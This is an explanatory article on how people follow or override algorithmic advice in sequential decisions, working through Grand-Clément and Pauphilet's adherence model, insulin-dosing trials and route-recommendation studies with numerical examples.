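# Human adherence to automated recommendations in sequential decisions

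## Automated advice, human discretion and sequential decisions

Human adherence to automated recommendations is the extent to which people follow an algorithm's advice. It matters wherever software recommends an action but a person makes the final decision, as when a doctor sets a dose or a pilot responds to a collision warning. Psychologists have studied adherence for decades. More recently, operations researchers and control engineers have begun to include it in their mathematical models, usually as a single probability that the person follows the recommendation.

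*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 149 adults with type 2 diabetes at three Chinese hospitals. Each day for five days, an AI system used hospital records to calculate insulin doses for the next 24 hours for about half of the patients. Physicians reviewed the doses on their morning rounds and either confirmed them or prescribed something else.

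The AI system in this task is the *advisor*. The physician is the *operator*, the person who receives the recommendation and makes the final decision. An *override* is a decision to act differently from the advisor's recommendation, and the *adherence rate*, θ, is the probability that the recommendation determines the operator's action. Physicians in the trial adopted 752 of 760 recommendations (98.9%), but this is only a rough estimate of θ because they would presumably have chosen some of those doses anyway.

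Glucose stayed in the target range 76.4% of the time in the AI group and 73.6% of the time in the group whose doses senior physicians chose themselves, so the AI group met the trial's criterion for doing no worse. Doctors overrode so few of the system's recommendations that this result almost entirely reflects the system's advice. The trial provides little evidence about how patients would fare if doctors refused a third of the doses.

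The same arrangement also occurs outside medicine. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) lists target accelerations for drivers, thermostat settings for households and irrigation volumes for farmers. *AI Recommendation Systems for Lane-Changing Using Adherence-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a system that suggests lane changes to a driver who controls steering and speed. In that model, the driver follows a suggestion with probability θ and otherwise acts as they would have without it.

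### The Markov decision process

Lane changes and insulin doses come in sequences, and sequences of choices are usually modeled as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022), the central paper on adherence in such problems, includes a simplified medical MDP.

An MDP has a set of *states*, the situations the decision-maker can be in. Their medical example has five states of health, from well to gravely ill, and a sixth for death. In each state the decision-maker picks an *action*: a low, medium or high dose of a drug. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state for every combination of state and action. Each step also brings a *reward*, a number measuring how good that step was. A low dose earns 20, a medium dose 15, a high dose 10, and death earns 0 from then on. The rewards therefore favour lower doses,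 as long as the patient survives.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the patient's earlier history. Where history does matter, the designer has to include it in the state. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this for real insulin dosing in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*. Their states summarise a patient's record over time, including past glucose readings and treatment, and the actions are doses. They had no table of transition probabilities, so they trained a model on the records of 12,981 inpatients to predict how a patient's glucose would change after a given dose.

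Later rewards usually count for less than early ones. A *discount factor* λ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward once for every step of delay, so that at λ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of its face value. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every state. The *return* of a policy is the expected discounted total of its rewards:

R = E[ r₀ + λr₁ + λ²r₂ + … ]

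where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the second, and E stands for the average over everything that chance might do.

A three-day course is short enough to work out by hand. Keep the rewards above and λ = 0.99, and invent some simple transitions. The patient starts out severely ill. A high dose on the first day makes the illness mild for certain. A low dose does so with probability 0.7, and with probability 0.3 the patient dies. Once the illness is mild it stays mild, whatever the dose. The policy "high dose when severe, low dose when mild" then has the return

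10 + 0.99 × 20 + 0.99² × 20 = 10 + 19.80 + 19.60 = 49.40.

The policy "always a low dose" earns 20 on the first day, but collects the later rewards only if the patient lives:

20 + 0.7 × (19.80 + 19.60) = 47.58.

The low dose leads by 20 to 10 after one day and by 33.86 to 29.80 after two. The high dose overtakes it on the third day.

### Why one refusal affects the other steps

An action in an MDP produces an immediate reward and affects which situations come next. The value of a recommendation therefore depends on what the operator will do later, including at steps where the operator refuses the advice.

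Suppose that the advisor in the three-day example recommends the better policy: high, low, low. The doctor accepts the high dose on the first day. On the second day the patient is better, but the doctor is cautious, overrides the advice and gives another high dose, then returns to the advice on the third. The returns now look like this:

| Dose on day 1 | Doctor follows the advice on days 2 and 3 | Doctor overrides on day 2 with a high dose |
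|---|---|---|
| High, as recommended | 49.40 | 39.50 |
| Low | 47.58 | 40.65 |

The high dose on day 1 is the better choice by 1.82 if the doctor goes on to follow the advice, but the worse choice by 1.15 if the doctor overrides it on day 2. The first day is the same in both cases. The high dose gives up early reward to secure two good days later, and the override spoils one of them.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a more worrying version, in which advice can lead operators into a state that they would never have entered alone and have no good habits for. Their example is a newly introduced treatment. A practitioner who accepts the recommendation to start it, but falls back on old routine for the next decision, may do worse than one who never used it. Similarly, a driver might take the advice to pull out and overtake, ignore the advice to move back in, and miss the exit.

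When patients arrive independently and the treatment of one has no effect on the next, refusing a recommendation affects only that patient. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that in repeated decisions like these, partial adherence lowers the return but does not change the best recommendation.

Where the steps do hang together, even a high adherence rate leaves few sequences intact. Take an operator who follows each recommendation with probability 0.9, independently of the other steps. The chance that ten steps in a row go as advised is

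0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

If an operator refuses one recommendation in ten, about 65% of ten-step courses will contain at least one override. For a 90% chance of a course with no overrides, the adherence rate at each step has to be about 0.99.

Both values occur in practice. In the trial by Wang and colleagues, physicians treated 16 patients over five days and adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. Ying and colleagues report 98.9% adoption of 760 recommendations for 75 patients, about ten per patient. That leaves eight overrides, which affected at most eight patients, so at least 67 of the 75 had every recommendation adopted.

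The result of this calculation depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If nine doctors in ten at a hospital always follow the advisor and the tenth never does, the average adherence rate is again 0.9. The patients' experience is very different, though, because 90% of the ten-step courses now follow the advice at every step and the rest never follow it.

### Advice and automatic action

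An adherence rate makes sense only where the operator makes the decision, and many automated systems give the operator a weaker role. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human factors standard, describes ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the system offers no help. At three successive higher levels, it suggests one alternative, carries out an action if the user approves, and gives the user a limited time to veto an action before it acts. Above these, it acts first and informs the user afterwards, and at the highest level it acts without human intervention.

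The important distinction on this scale is between approval and veto, because it determines what happens when the user does nothing. If a busy doctor never opens the advisor's message, the recommendation has no effect under a rule of approval but is carried out under a rule of veto. Two systems with identical software and identical users could therefore have very different shares of recommendations carried out, and the difference would not reflect what the users thought of the advice. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA standard advises designers to have the system do no more than suggest a preferred action.

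Systems for insulin treatment cover most of the range. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review of randomised trials, groups decision support for doctors with closed-loop systems, in which a pump automatically adjusts insulin using continuous glucose readings. Only decision support has an adherence rate in the sense defined above.

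A system can also move along the scale while it is in use. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported on a scheme in which Nolla Health's AI system writes first prescriptions for acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact until the 500th patient, and then checks only a weekly sample. In the first stage the physician can refuse the system's advice before a prescription is issued, but in the second the physician can only correct it afterwards.

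### Misuse and disuse

Leaving the decision with a person helps only if the person tends to reject the advice at the right moments. In 1997 the human factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley called neglect or underuse of automation *disuse* and overreliance on it *misuse*, terms the field still uses. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) turned these terms into a test of rational choice. Under this test, disuse is ignoring an aid when relying on it would bring the better result, and misuse is relying on it when ignoring it would be better.

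Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse of automation to false alarms, which often occur because designers overlook how rare the event is. Suppose that a fault is present in one check out of 1,000, and that an alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds in 1% of the checks without a fault. In 100,000 checks, it will sound 99 times when there is a fault and 999 times when there is none. An operator who learns from experience that about ten alarms in eleven are false may reasonably stop reacting, but will then miss the real faults too.

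Dzindolet and colleagues found that people relied both too much and too little on an automated aid, in experiments with much the same task. Participants saw about 200 slides of terrain, each for roughly three quarters of a second, and judged whether a soldier was in the picture. In one experiment, they saw the aid's verdict before they answered. Their error rate was 0.27 when the aid was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, and they tended to rely too much on the aid whether it was accurate 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. In other experiments, participants saw the verdict only after they had answered. At the end, they chose whether a reward in cafeteria coupons would depend on their own answers or on the aid's. Among those who had learned that the aid was far better than they were, 81% still chose their own answers.

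The researchers attribute the reversal to timing: people who see a verdict first rely on it instead of looking for themselves. That is plausible, but the first experiment measured many small judgements and the second a single choice about whom to back, and people may well treat those differently. Either way, the adherence rate alone cannot distinguish misuse from disuse. An operator with θ = 0.9 may be refusing the one bad recommendation in ten, or refusing a good one and accepting the bad one.

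### The assumption of full adherence

For a long time, most designers of advisory systems did not include adherence, θ, in their models. They computed the policy with the highest return and recommended it, assuming, as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet put it, that an operator convinced of its value would follow it throughout. This assumption was convenient because standard algorithms solve an MDP efficiently when one decision-maker controls every action. Refusals seemed like a problem for others to solve through training or a clearer display. Engineers also tried to improve the joint result by making the aid more reliable. Dzindolet and colleagues cite an early warning against this from Sorkin and Woods, who showed in a 1985 analysis of a monitoring task that the best alarm setting for the aid alone was not the best for the aid and the human together. Even researchers who designed simple or interpretable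 policies so that people would accept them assumed that people would then accept them every time.

Overrides can be far too common for that. In a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha, merchants rejected 71% of a tool's recommendations. London Business School's *The best decisions are not the best advice* (2024), a summary of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's work, contrasts two responses. Earlier research mostly asked why people deviate and how to make them comply, while the newer approach takes the deviations as given and changes the advice. When refusals are expected, it may be better to recommend something other than the best action, as the three-day example suggests. Choosing that recommendation requires a model of when the operator will refuse. The simplest candidate is a single probability of refusal that applies at every step.

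## Refusal modelled as a probability

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, whose paper circulated from 2022 and appeared in the January 2026 print issue of *Management Science*, put that single probability into one equation:

effective policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × baseline policy

The *recommended policy* is what the advisor tells the operator to do in each state. The *baseline policy* is what the operator would do without advice, which a designer can estimate from past decisions or take from the current standard of care. The *effective policy* is what the operator actually does, following some recommendations and refusing others. The adherence rate θ is the probability that the operator follows a recommendation, so the effective policy matches the recommended policy at θ = 1 and the baseline policy at θ = 0.

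The equation applies to each action in each state. Suppose a doctor treating a severely ill patient without advice would give a low dose with probability 0.6, a medium dose with probability 0.3 and a high dose with probability 0.1. The advisor recommends the high dose, and θ is 0.7. The patient receives the high dose with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73, the medium dose with probability 0.09 and the low dose with probability 0.18. The probability of the high dose is above 0.7 because a doctor who ignores the advice still chooses it one time in ten.

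The advisor seeks the recommended policy that gives the effective policy the highest return. One option is to recommend only what the operator already does, which changes nothing at any value of θ. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the best advice can consist of one fixed action for each state, regardless of the date or the history. The effective policy usually remains random because the operator sometimes refuses the advice.

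A similar mixture occurs in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and takes some actions at random to explore. In 2019 Shani, Efroni and Mannor worked out policies that allow for those random actions in advance. The mathematics is close to that of adherence, but the designer of a learning program chooses how often it departs from its policy, while the designer of an advisor can't choose how often the operator refuses.

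### Reasons for refusal

The equation does not include the operator's reason for refusing. Three doctors can have the same θ even if one distrusts algorithms in general, another has information about the patient that the advisor lacks, and the third gives side effects more weight than the advisor does.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet deliberately leave the reasons for refusal out of their model. They argue that the advisor usually cannot observe these reasons, so refusals look random to it whatever the cause. A model built around one cause, such as distrust, could also be badly wrong when people refuse for another reason. They cite a theoretical study by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a rational operator tries to learn whether a machine is more accurate than the operator. Under some conditions, the operator's opinion swings back and forth forever. Such a person might accept a recommendation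 on one visit to a state and refuse it on the next, much as the random model predicts.

This is a good reason to start with a simple model when there are no data on motives, but it doesn't show that refusals are unrelated to the quality of the advice.

### Independent refusals

The equation gives the best advice for several kinds of behaviour, not only when the operator decides at random, independently at each step, whether to follow it. To show this, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet introduce an adherence decision, u, for every state and time. It equals 1 if the operator follows the advice, 0 if they fall back on the baseline, and a value in between if they mix the two. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet then vary the rule that produces u and ask which advice is best under each rule.

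In the random version, u has an average of θ in every state, and its values at different times are independent. Its distribution does not otherwise matter. If θ is 0.7, the operator could toss a coin that comes up "follow" with probability 0.7, or follow at a rate that varies between 0.5 and 0.9 from step to step and averages 0.7. The decisions for different states at the same moment may depend on each other, since the operator is in only one state at a time.

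The proof requires independence over time because a return depends on products of probabilities. For example, the chance that a patient reaches a certain condition on day 3 depends on what the doctor does on days 1 and 2. The proof replaces every random u with its average, θ, which works only when the average of a product equals the product of the averages. As with the ten-step courses earlier, the result changes if one decision covers several steps.

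The difference can change which advice is best. The three-day example shows this when the doctor's own habit is to give a high dose every day. The advisor can recommend a high dose on day 1 and low doses afterwards, or low doses throughout. In each row below, doctors follow 60% of the recommendations on average, and the advisor cannot tell one doctor from another.

| How doctors refuse | Return from advising high, low, low | Return from advising low, low, low |
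|---|---|---|
| Every doctor decides afresh each day, with θ = 0.6 | 41.52 | 41.85 |
| Half of the doctors have θ = 0.9 and half have θ = 0.3 | 41.52 | 41.32 |
| 60% of doctors always follow and 40% never do | 41.52 | 40.43 |

A low dose on day 1 gains 10 in immediate reward but carries a 30% risk of death, which would forfeit the next two days. When every doctor decides afresh, those two days are worth 31.52 on average, so the expected loss is about 9.5 and the low dose is better. When a doctor who accepts the advice on day 1 will also accept it afterwards, the two days are worth 39.40, so the expected loss rises to 11.8 and the high dose is better.

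Grand-Clément and Pauphilet solve the all-or-nothing case in the bottom row. The expected return there is θ times the return under full adherence plus (1 − θ) times the baseline return, so the best advice is the best policy, whatever θ is. Other versions in which a random draw persists remain unsolved. In one, each operator has a personal rate between 0 and 1 and keeps it throughout, as in the middle row. In another, the operator draws a separate rate for each state once and keeps it. The middle row shows that using the average rate in the equation can give the wrong advice in such cases. This gap in the theory matters because a lasting personal rate, or a habit tied to certain situations, describes most people more naturally than a fresh draw at every step.

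### Operators who choose the worst rate

An operator may also have goals that conflict with the advisor's. For a cautious answer, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet assume that the operator picks the adherence rate that makes the return as low as possible, within the range from θ to 1. They consider four versions of this adversary:

- The operator picks a separate rate for every state and every time.
- The operator picks a rate for each state and keeps it over time.
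- The operator picks a rate for each time and applies it in all states.
- The operator picks one rate for everything.

The best advice is the same in all four versions and under the original equation. Against that advice, the adversary with the most freedom can do no more damage than the one limited to a single number.

In any given state, the expected return is linear in the adherence rate, so the worst rate is at one end of the range, θ or 1. It could be 1 only if the recommended action were worse than the operator's usual behaviour. The best advice never includes such an action, because the advisor could have recommended the usual behaviour instead. The worst rate is therefore θ in every state and at every time, and an adversary restricted to a single rate can still choose it.

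When the advice is poor, the four versions can give different returns. Suppose that the rate must be at least 0.9 in the three-day example and the advisor recommends low doses throughout, which is now the inferior advice. An adversary with full freedom always follows the advice on day 1, to take the risk of death, and then refuses it as often as allowed, which gives a return of 46.20. An adversary that must use one rate for all three days can lower the return only to 46.33.

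Even under this adversary, an operator who refuses a recommendation does what they would have done without advice, rather than the most harmful thing available. θ is now the minimum adherence rate instead of the average. For example, a doctor may follow 95% of routine recommendations but only 50% of those for critical patients, who make up one in nine cases. The doctor's average adherence is 0.9, but the guarantee holds only for θ = 0.5.

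### A limit on the number of changes

People may be willing to change a few habits but not many. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet model this as an operator who follows the advice in at most k states and keeps to the baseline in all others. As before, they assume the worst choice of states. The limit of k states makes the problem computationally hard. Even when the recommended policy is fixed, no known efficient method finds the worst set of states for every problem of this kind.

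When the operator can follow the advice in at most k states, the adversary can no longer treat each state separately. Following the advice in one state leaves fewer others where the operator can follow it, and its effect depends on which other states are chosen. For example, an operator who accepts the advice to start a new treatment does more harm if they don't also follow the advice on how to continue it. With 100 states and k = 10, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose exactly ten.

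Many problems with large numbers of combinations have shortcuts, so the number of combinations alone doesn't prove that this one is hard. The proof translates a retail problem already known to be hard into this one. In the retail problem, a shop may display at most k products, and customers who do not find their favourite move on to another product or leave. Displaying a product corresponds to following the advice in a state. Unless a very widely held conjecture in computer science is false, no efficient method can always get arbitrarily close to the right answer. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also give a formulation that standard optimisation software can attempt, so some practical cases can still be solved.

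### Two definitions of θ

*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the same symbol for a different quantity. Its θ(s,a) is the total probability that the operator takes action a in state s after the advisor recommends it, including cases in which the operator would have chosen that action anyway. The model spreads the remaining probability over the other actions in proportion to the baseline. The advisor can also defer, which means it gives no advice at that step and the operator follows the baseline.

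Write A for this total probability, and b for the probability that the operator would choose the recommended action without advice. For a single recommended action, the two definitions are related by

A = θ + (1 − θ)b and θ = (A − b) / (1 − b).

In the example at the start of the section, b is 0.1 and θ is 0.7, so A is 0.73. Under the definition of Chen and colleagues, the other 0.27 goes to the low and medium doses in the ratio 0.6 to 0.3. That makes 0.18 and 0.09, exactly as before. The two models describe the same behaviour once the numbers have been converted, but confusing them can produce large errors:

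| Chance of the recommended action without advice (b) | A when θ = 0.7 | θ when A = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0 |

Published adoption rates, such as the 90.2% in the trial by Wang and colleagues, resemble A more than θ. If the physicians in that trial would have chosen the same dose half the time without advice, θ was about 0.80. If they would have chosen it 90% of the time, θ was 0.02, and the advisor had almost no influence.

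When A is smaller than b, the conversion gives a negative θ, which the original equation excludes. In this case, the recommendation makes the operator less likely to take the recommended action. The formula in Chen and colleagues' model allows this, but their proof that higher adherence never lowers the best achievable return assumes that it does not happen. If b is 1, the operator would certainly take the recommended action anyway. The alternatives then have no baseline probability to determine how a refusal is spread over them, and θ has no effect on behaviour in the original equation.

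### Rates that depend on the state or the action

The assumption that θ is the same in all situations is easy to relax. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest that doctors may be more inclined to override an algorithm when a patient is in critical condition, and they allow a separate adherence rate for each state. Their main results still hold, including that raising the rate in one or more states never lowers the return that the best advice can achieve.

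Adherence rates may also depend on the recommended action. Doctors may well accept a dose close to their usual one more readily than a drastic change. But giving each action its own θ in the original equation doesn't work, because the resulting probabilities may not sum to 1. Suppose the advisor recommends a high dose, the doctor usually gives a low dose, and the adherence rates are 0.5 for high and 0.9 for low. The equation gives the high dose a probability of 0.5 and the low dose a probability of 0.1, which sum to only 0.6. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet solve this by having the advisor recommend an action first. The operator then follows it with the probability set for that action, and otherwise takes their usual action. In the example, the high and low doses then each have probability 0.5.

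Chen and colleagues use such rates in a simulated version of the video game *Flappy Bird*, where the player steers a bird around walls to collect stars. The simulated player follows most advice with probability 0.9 but follows advice to jump two cells with probability 0.7. Chen and colleagues assumed these rates to test the algorithms and did not measure them in players.

If adherence rates differ between actions, the best recommendation may not be the best action, even for a single decision. Suppose a high dose is worth 10, a medium dose 6 and the doctor's usual low dose 0. If the doctor would accept the high dose with probability 0.4 and the medium dose with probability 0.9, recommending the high dose yields 4 on average and the medium dose 5.4. If both rates were the same, the high dose would always be the better recommendation. The earlier result that partial adherence doesn't change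 the best advice for independent patients therefore depends on the rate being the same for every recommendation.

The rate can depend on many features of a recommendation. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) models people who receive route advice during an evacuation. The probability that they follow it depends on how much longer the recommended route takes, how familiar it is and how well earlier recommendations turned out. A logistic function, an S-shaped curve, turns these factors into a number between 0 and 1. Travellers who refuse take one known default route, the shortest one on empty roads. Familiar routes often meet on the same few roads, so refusals can bring back the congestion that the advice was meant to prevent.

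### What people do after a refusal

A baseline policy or a default route specifies what happens when the operator refuses a recommendation. Sometimes the designer doesn't know what the operator will do instead. *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (Bang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) uses past trips to predict whether a driver will take a recommended route. The training data record whether the driver complied but not which other route the driver chose, so the researchers assume that all the alternatives are equally likely. With four routes and a compliance probability of 0.7, each of the three alternatives has a probability of 0.1.

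This is convenient but rarely plausible, since few people who reject a recommended route are as likely to take a long detour as the next-best road. It also does not match the simulated drivers on whom Bang and colleagues test their system, who favour routes with less risk, shorter travel times and lower tolls. The prediction model correctly predicts whether drivers comply roughly 86% of the time, but this figure does not cover where they go when they refuse.

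*Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy*, from November 2026, drops both the baseline and the equal split. Its model is a general response distribution,

P(action | recommendation, context),

which gives the probability of every action for every recommendation in a given context. The models above are special cases of it. It can also represent a driver who goes halfway, for instance by speeding up a little after advice to speed up a lot. A single θ would count that as a refusal.

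The paper applies the idea to a simulated driver who follows another car and can choose among five accelerations. Each has a known loss, and the smallest loss comes from speeding up gently, at 0.5 m/s². The simulated driver follows every recommendation with the same probability, but does different things after refusing. The losses and response probabilities in the paper give these results for two of the recommendations:

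| Recommended acceleration | Loss if the driver follows | Most common action after a refusal | Average loss with 45% compliance | Average loss with 80% compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s² | 0.886 | speeding up at 1 m/s² | 0.916 | 0.897 |
| 0.5 m/s² | 0.820 | braking at 1 m/s² | 1.023 | 0.894 |

At 45% compliance, it is better to recommend a steady speed, even though gentle acceleration (0.5 m/s²) is the better action. Drivers who refuse to accelerate gently mostly brake, which is the worst of the five actions, while those who refuse to hold their speed mostly accelerate. At 80% compliance, fewer drivers refuse, and gentle acceleration becomes the best recommendation by a very small margin. If refusals were assumed to split equally among the other actions, recommending gentle acceleration would always look best.

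The researchers made up the response probabilities, so the example cannot show how often real drivers behave like this. It does show that one compliance rate may be too little information even for a single decision. The drawback of the general model is that it needs a lot of data. With five possible actions, it has 20 independent probabilities in every context, while a model with a single θ and a baseline policy has five. The designer can also learn little from past trips about how drivers would respond to recommendations that nobody has yet made.

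### Refusal and the quality of the advice

The extra probabilities do not remove one assumption that all of these models share. Given the state and the recommendation, the operator's response carries no information about whether the advice is wrong. In terms of probabilities,

P(follow | state, advice is right) = P(follow | state, advice is wrong).

The state here means what the advisor has on record. Suppose the advisor recommends the same insulin dose for 1,000 hospital patients with identical records. The dose is right for 900 of them but too high for the other 100, who have skipped lunch, which the records do not show. At θ = 0.9, with a lower dose as the baseline, the model predicts that 90 of these 100 patients will receive too much insulin. A doctor who asks about lunch and refuses the advice only for the patients who skipped it also follows 900 of the 1,000 recommendations, but gives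 no patient too much. A separate θ for each state would not help, because all 1,000 patients are in the same state.

Modelling refusal as a probability limits what overrides can achieve. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet note that if the recommended policy is optimal for the MDP, mixing it with the baseline can never improve on it. In the model, an override can therefore help only where the advice is flawed and the operator's habit is better. They acknowledge that representing an operator who knows things the advisor does not would require a richer model. Researchers can test whether real operators have such knowledge by checking whether they follow correct recommendations more often than incorrect ones when the recorded state is the same.

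## What partial adherence does to the value of advice

Half the adherence brings half the benefit if a decision has no effect on later ones. But when decisions are connected, following good advice half of the time can be much worse than never receiving it.

### Decisions that do not affect each other

Suppose that a recommended dose is worth 10 to a patient and the doctor's usual dose is worth 6. A doctor who follows the recommendation with probability θ, and otherwise gives the usual dose, achieves on average

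10θ + 6(1 − θ) = 6 + 4θ.

This is a weighted average of the value under full adherence and the value without advice. At θ = 0.5 it is 8, so the patient gets half of the possible gain of 4. θ does not affect which dose to recommend. Recommending a dose worth 9 would give 6 + 3θ, which is lower than 6 + 4θ whenever θ is above zero.

As with the independent patients mentioned earlier, the same is true of a long series of decisions if no action changes what comes next. The result also requires the operator to do the same thing after refusing any recommendation. The drivers in the car-following example did not: those who refused to accelerate gently mostly braked. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* gives a test for when such reactions cannot matter. Let Δ be the extra loss from the second-best action compared with the best, D the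 extra loss from the worst action, and κ the highest rate at which people do something other than what the advisor recommends. The best action is then certain to be the best recommendation if

(1 − κ)Δ > κD.

In the car-following example, Δ is 0.066 and D is 0.473, so the condition holds as long as drivers depart from fewer than about 12% of recommendations. At 90% compliance, a designer could recommend gentle acceleration without knowing what drivers do when they don't comply. At 80%, three of the five accelerations remain candidates. The test is cautious because it allows for the most harmful departures possible.

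### A new treatment and an old habit

The weighted average no longer applies when an action changes the situations that follow. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give the example of a new treatment that an operator starts on advice and then continues out of habit. The example comes from a five-state MDP. In their version, state 2 could represent the new treatment, and the other labels below extend that reading.

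| State | Reward per step | Operator's habit | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Start | 0 | go to 3 | go to 2 |
| 2. New treatment | 0.1 | go to 5 | go to 4 |
| 3. Usual treatment | 0 | go to 4 | go to 5 |
| 4. Good outcome | 1 | permanent | permanent |
| 5. Bad outcome | 0 | permanent | permanent |

With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 when it begins. The good outcome begins two steps after the start, so it is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.10 at the start. An operator without advice gives the usual treatment and reaches the good outcome, for a return of 8.10. An operator who follows all the advice reaches it just as quickly and also collects 0.1 on the way, which is worth 0.09 at the start, for a return of 8.19. Following all the advice is therefore slightly better than giving the usual treatment.

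The operator's habit in state 2 is harmful, but it does damage only if the advice leads the operator there. (The advice in state 3 is also harmful, for a reason explained below.)

An operator who decides afresh at each step, and follows with probability θ, can take four paths:

| First recommendation | Second recommendation | Outcome | Probability | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | Follow | Good | θ² | 8.19 |
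| Follow | Refuse | Bad | θ(1 − θ) | 0.09 |
| Refuse | Follow | Bad | (1 − θ)θ | 0 |
| Refuse | Refuse | Good | (1 − θ)² | 8.10 |

The expected return is the sum of the four returns, each multiplied by its probability:

R(θ) = 8.19θ² + 0.09θ(1 − θ) + 8.10(1 − θ)².

At θ = 0.5, each path has a probability of one quarter. The operator reaches the good outcome only by following both recommendations or refusing both, which happens half of the time. The return is therefore about 4.10, half of what the operator achieves alone.

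Subtracting the return without advice shows when the advice is worth having:

R(θ) − 8.10 = θ[0.09 − 16.2(1 − θ)].

The bracket is positive only if 1 − θ is below 0.09/16.2, or 1/180. The advice therefore beats the operator's habit only when θ is above about 0.994. An operator who refuses one recommendation in 100 would be better off without the advisor. For any discount factor λ, the break-even point is

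1 − 0.1(1 − λ)/(2λ).

With this advice, the return falls from 8.10 at θ = 0 to its lowest point near θ = 0.5, then rises as adherence increases further. A training programme that raised adherence from 0.1 to 0.5 would lower the return from 6.65 to 4.10. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's result that higher adherence never lowers the return applies only when the advisor adjusts its recommendations to the adherence rate.

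### Advice for states off the planned route

Part of the damage comes from the advice in state 3, where the advisor recommends the step that leads to the bad outcome. If the advisor assumes full adherence, then in its calculation the operator never gives the usual treatment and so never reaches state 3. Its advice there has no effect on the return calculated from the start, so good and bad recommendations are tied. But an operator who refuses the first recommendation does reach state 3, and may then follow the bad one.

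It costs nothing to correct this. If the advisor recommends the good outcome from state 3, it agrees with the operator's habit, and everyone who refuses the new treatment ends up well. The return becomes

R(θ) = 8.10 + θ[0.09 − 8.10(1 − θ)].

At θ = 0.5 this is 6.12 instead of 4.10. The break-even point falls to 1 − 1/90, or about 0.989, because only one of the two mixed paths now ends badly. Its general formula becomes 1 − 0.1(1 − λ)/λ, without the factor of 2. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give both formulas, the one with the 2 for the original advice and the one without it for the corrected advice. Above 0.989, the corrected advice is the best available. Below that, the best advice is to continue the usual treatment.

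Methods that calculate the best action in every state, including states the plan never reaches, make this correction automatically, but a planner that searches only for the best route from the starting point may not. The difference would not be noticeable if people followed every recommendation.

### One decision for the whole course

So far the operator has made a fresh decision at every step. Suppose instead that the operator decides only once, with equal probability, to follow every recommendation or none. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest that an operator might do this out of concern for consistency. The two mixed paths then disappear, so half of the courses return 8.19 and the other half 8.10, for an average of about 8.15.

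The average adherence rate is still 0.5, but the return is about twice as high. The table shows the same comparison at other rates. The return without advice is always 8.10.

| Adherence rate | Fresh decisions, original advice | Fresh decisions, corrected advice | One decision for the whole course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.65 | 7.38 | 8.11 |
| 0.5 | 4.10 | 6.12 | 8.15 |
| 0.9 | 6.72 | 7.45 | 8.18 |
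| 0.99 | 8.03 | 8.11 | 8.19 |

Under the original advice, an operator who always accepts exactly one of the two recommendations, chosen by coin toss, does worse than one who decides afresh at each step. Someone who feels that one concession to the machine is enough might behave a little like this. The adherence rate is still 0.5 at each step, but every course ends in the bad outcome, and the return is 0.045. An adherence rate of 0.5 is therefore compatible with any return from 0.045 to 8.145, depending on how the two decisions are correlated.

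Under the corrected advice, the advisor helps only if the follow-through rate, the probability that an operator who has started the new treatment follows the advice on how to continue it, is above 0.989. An operator who accepts the new treatment only one time in ten but always follows through gains a little from the advice. An operator who accepts it nine times in ten and follows through 95% of the time loses 0.28 on average. Ranking the two by how often they accept the new treatment would therefore put them in the wrong order.

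### How much follow-through a plan needs

The requirement of 0.989 is so strict because the new treatment offers very little and puts a great deal at risk. For any plan with two steps, let G be the gain over no advice if the operator completes it, and L the loss if the operator stops after the first step. Starting the plan is worthwhile on average if the follow-through rate is above

L / (G + L).

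In the five-state example, G is 0.09 and L is 8.01, which gives 0.989 again.

*Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük and Doshi-Velez, 2025) gives an example in which a much lower follow-through rate is enough. The example has two decisions and no discounting. The operator's habit earns 1 each time, for a total of 2. The recommended plan earns only 0.5 at first but makes 2.5 available at the second decision, for a total of 3. An operator who takes the first step and then returns to habit earns 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, which is less than with no advice. G is 1 and L is 0.5, so the advice helps on average if the follow-through rate is above one third. At a rate of one half, operators who start the plan earn 2.25 on average.

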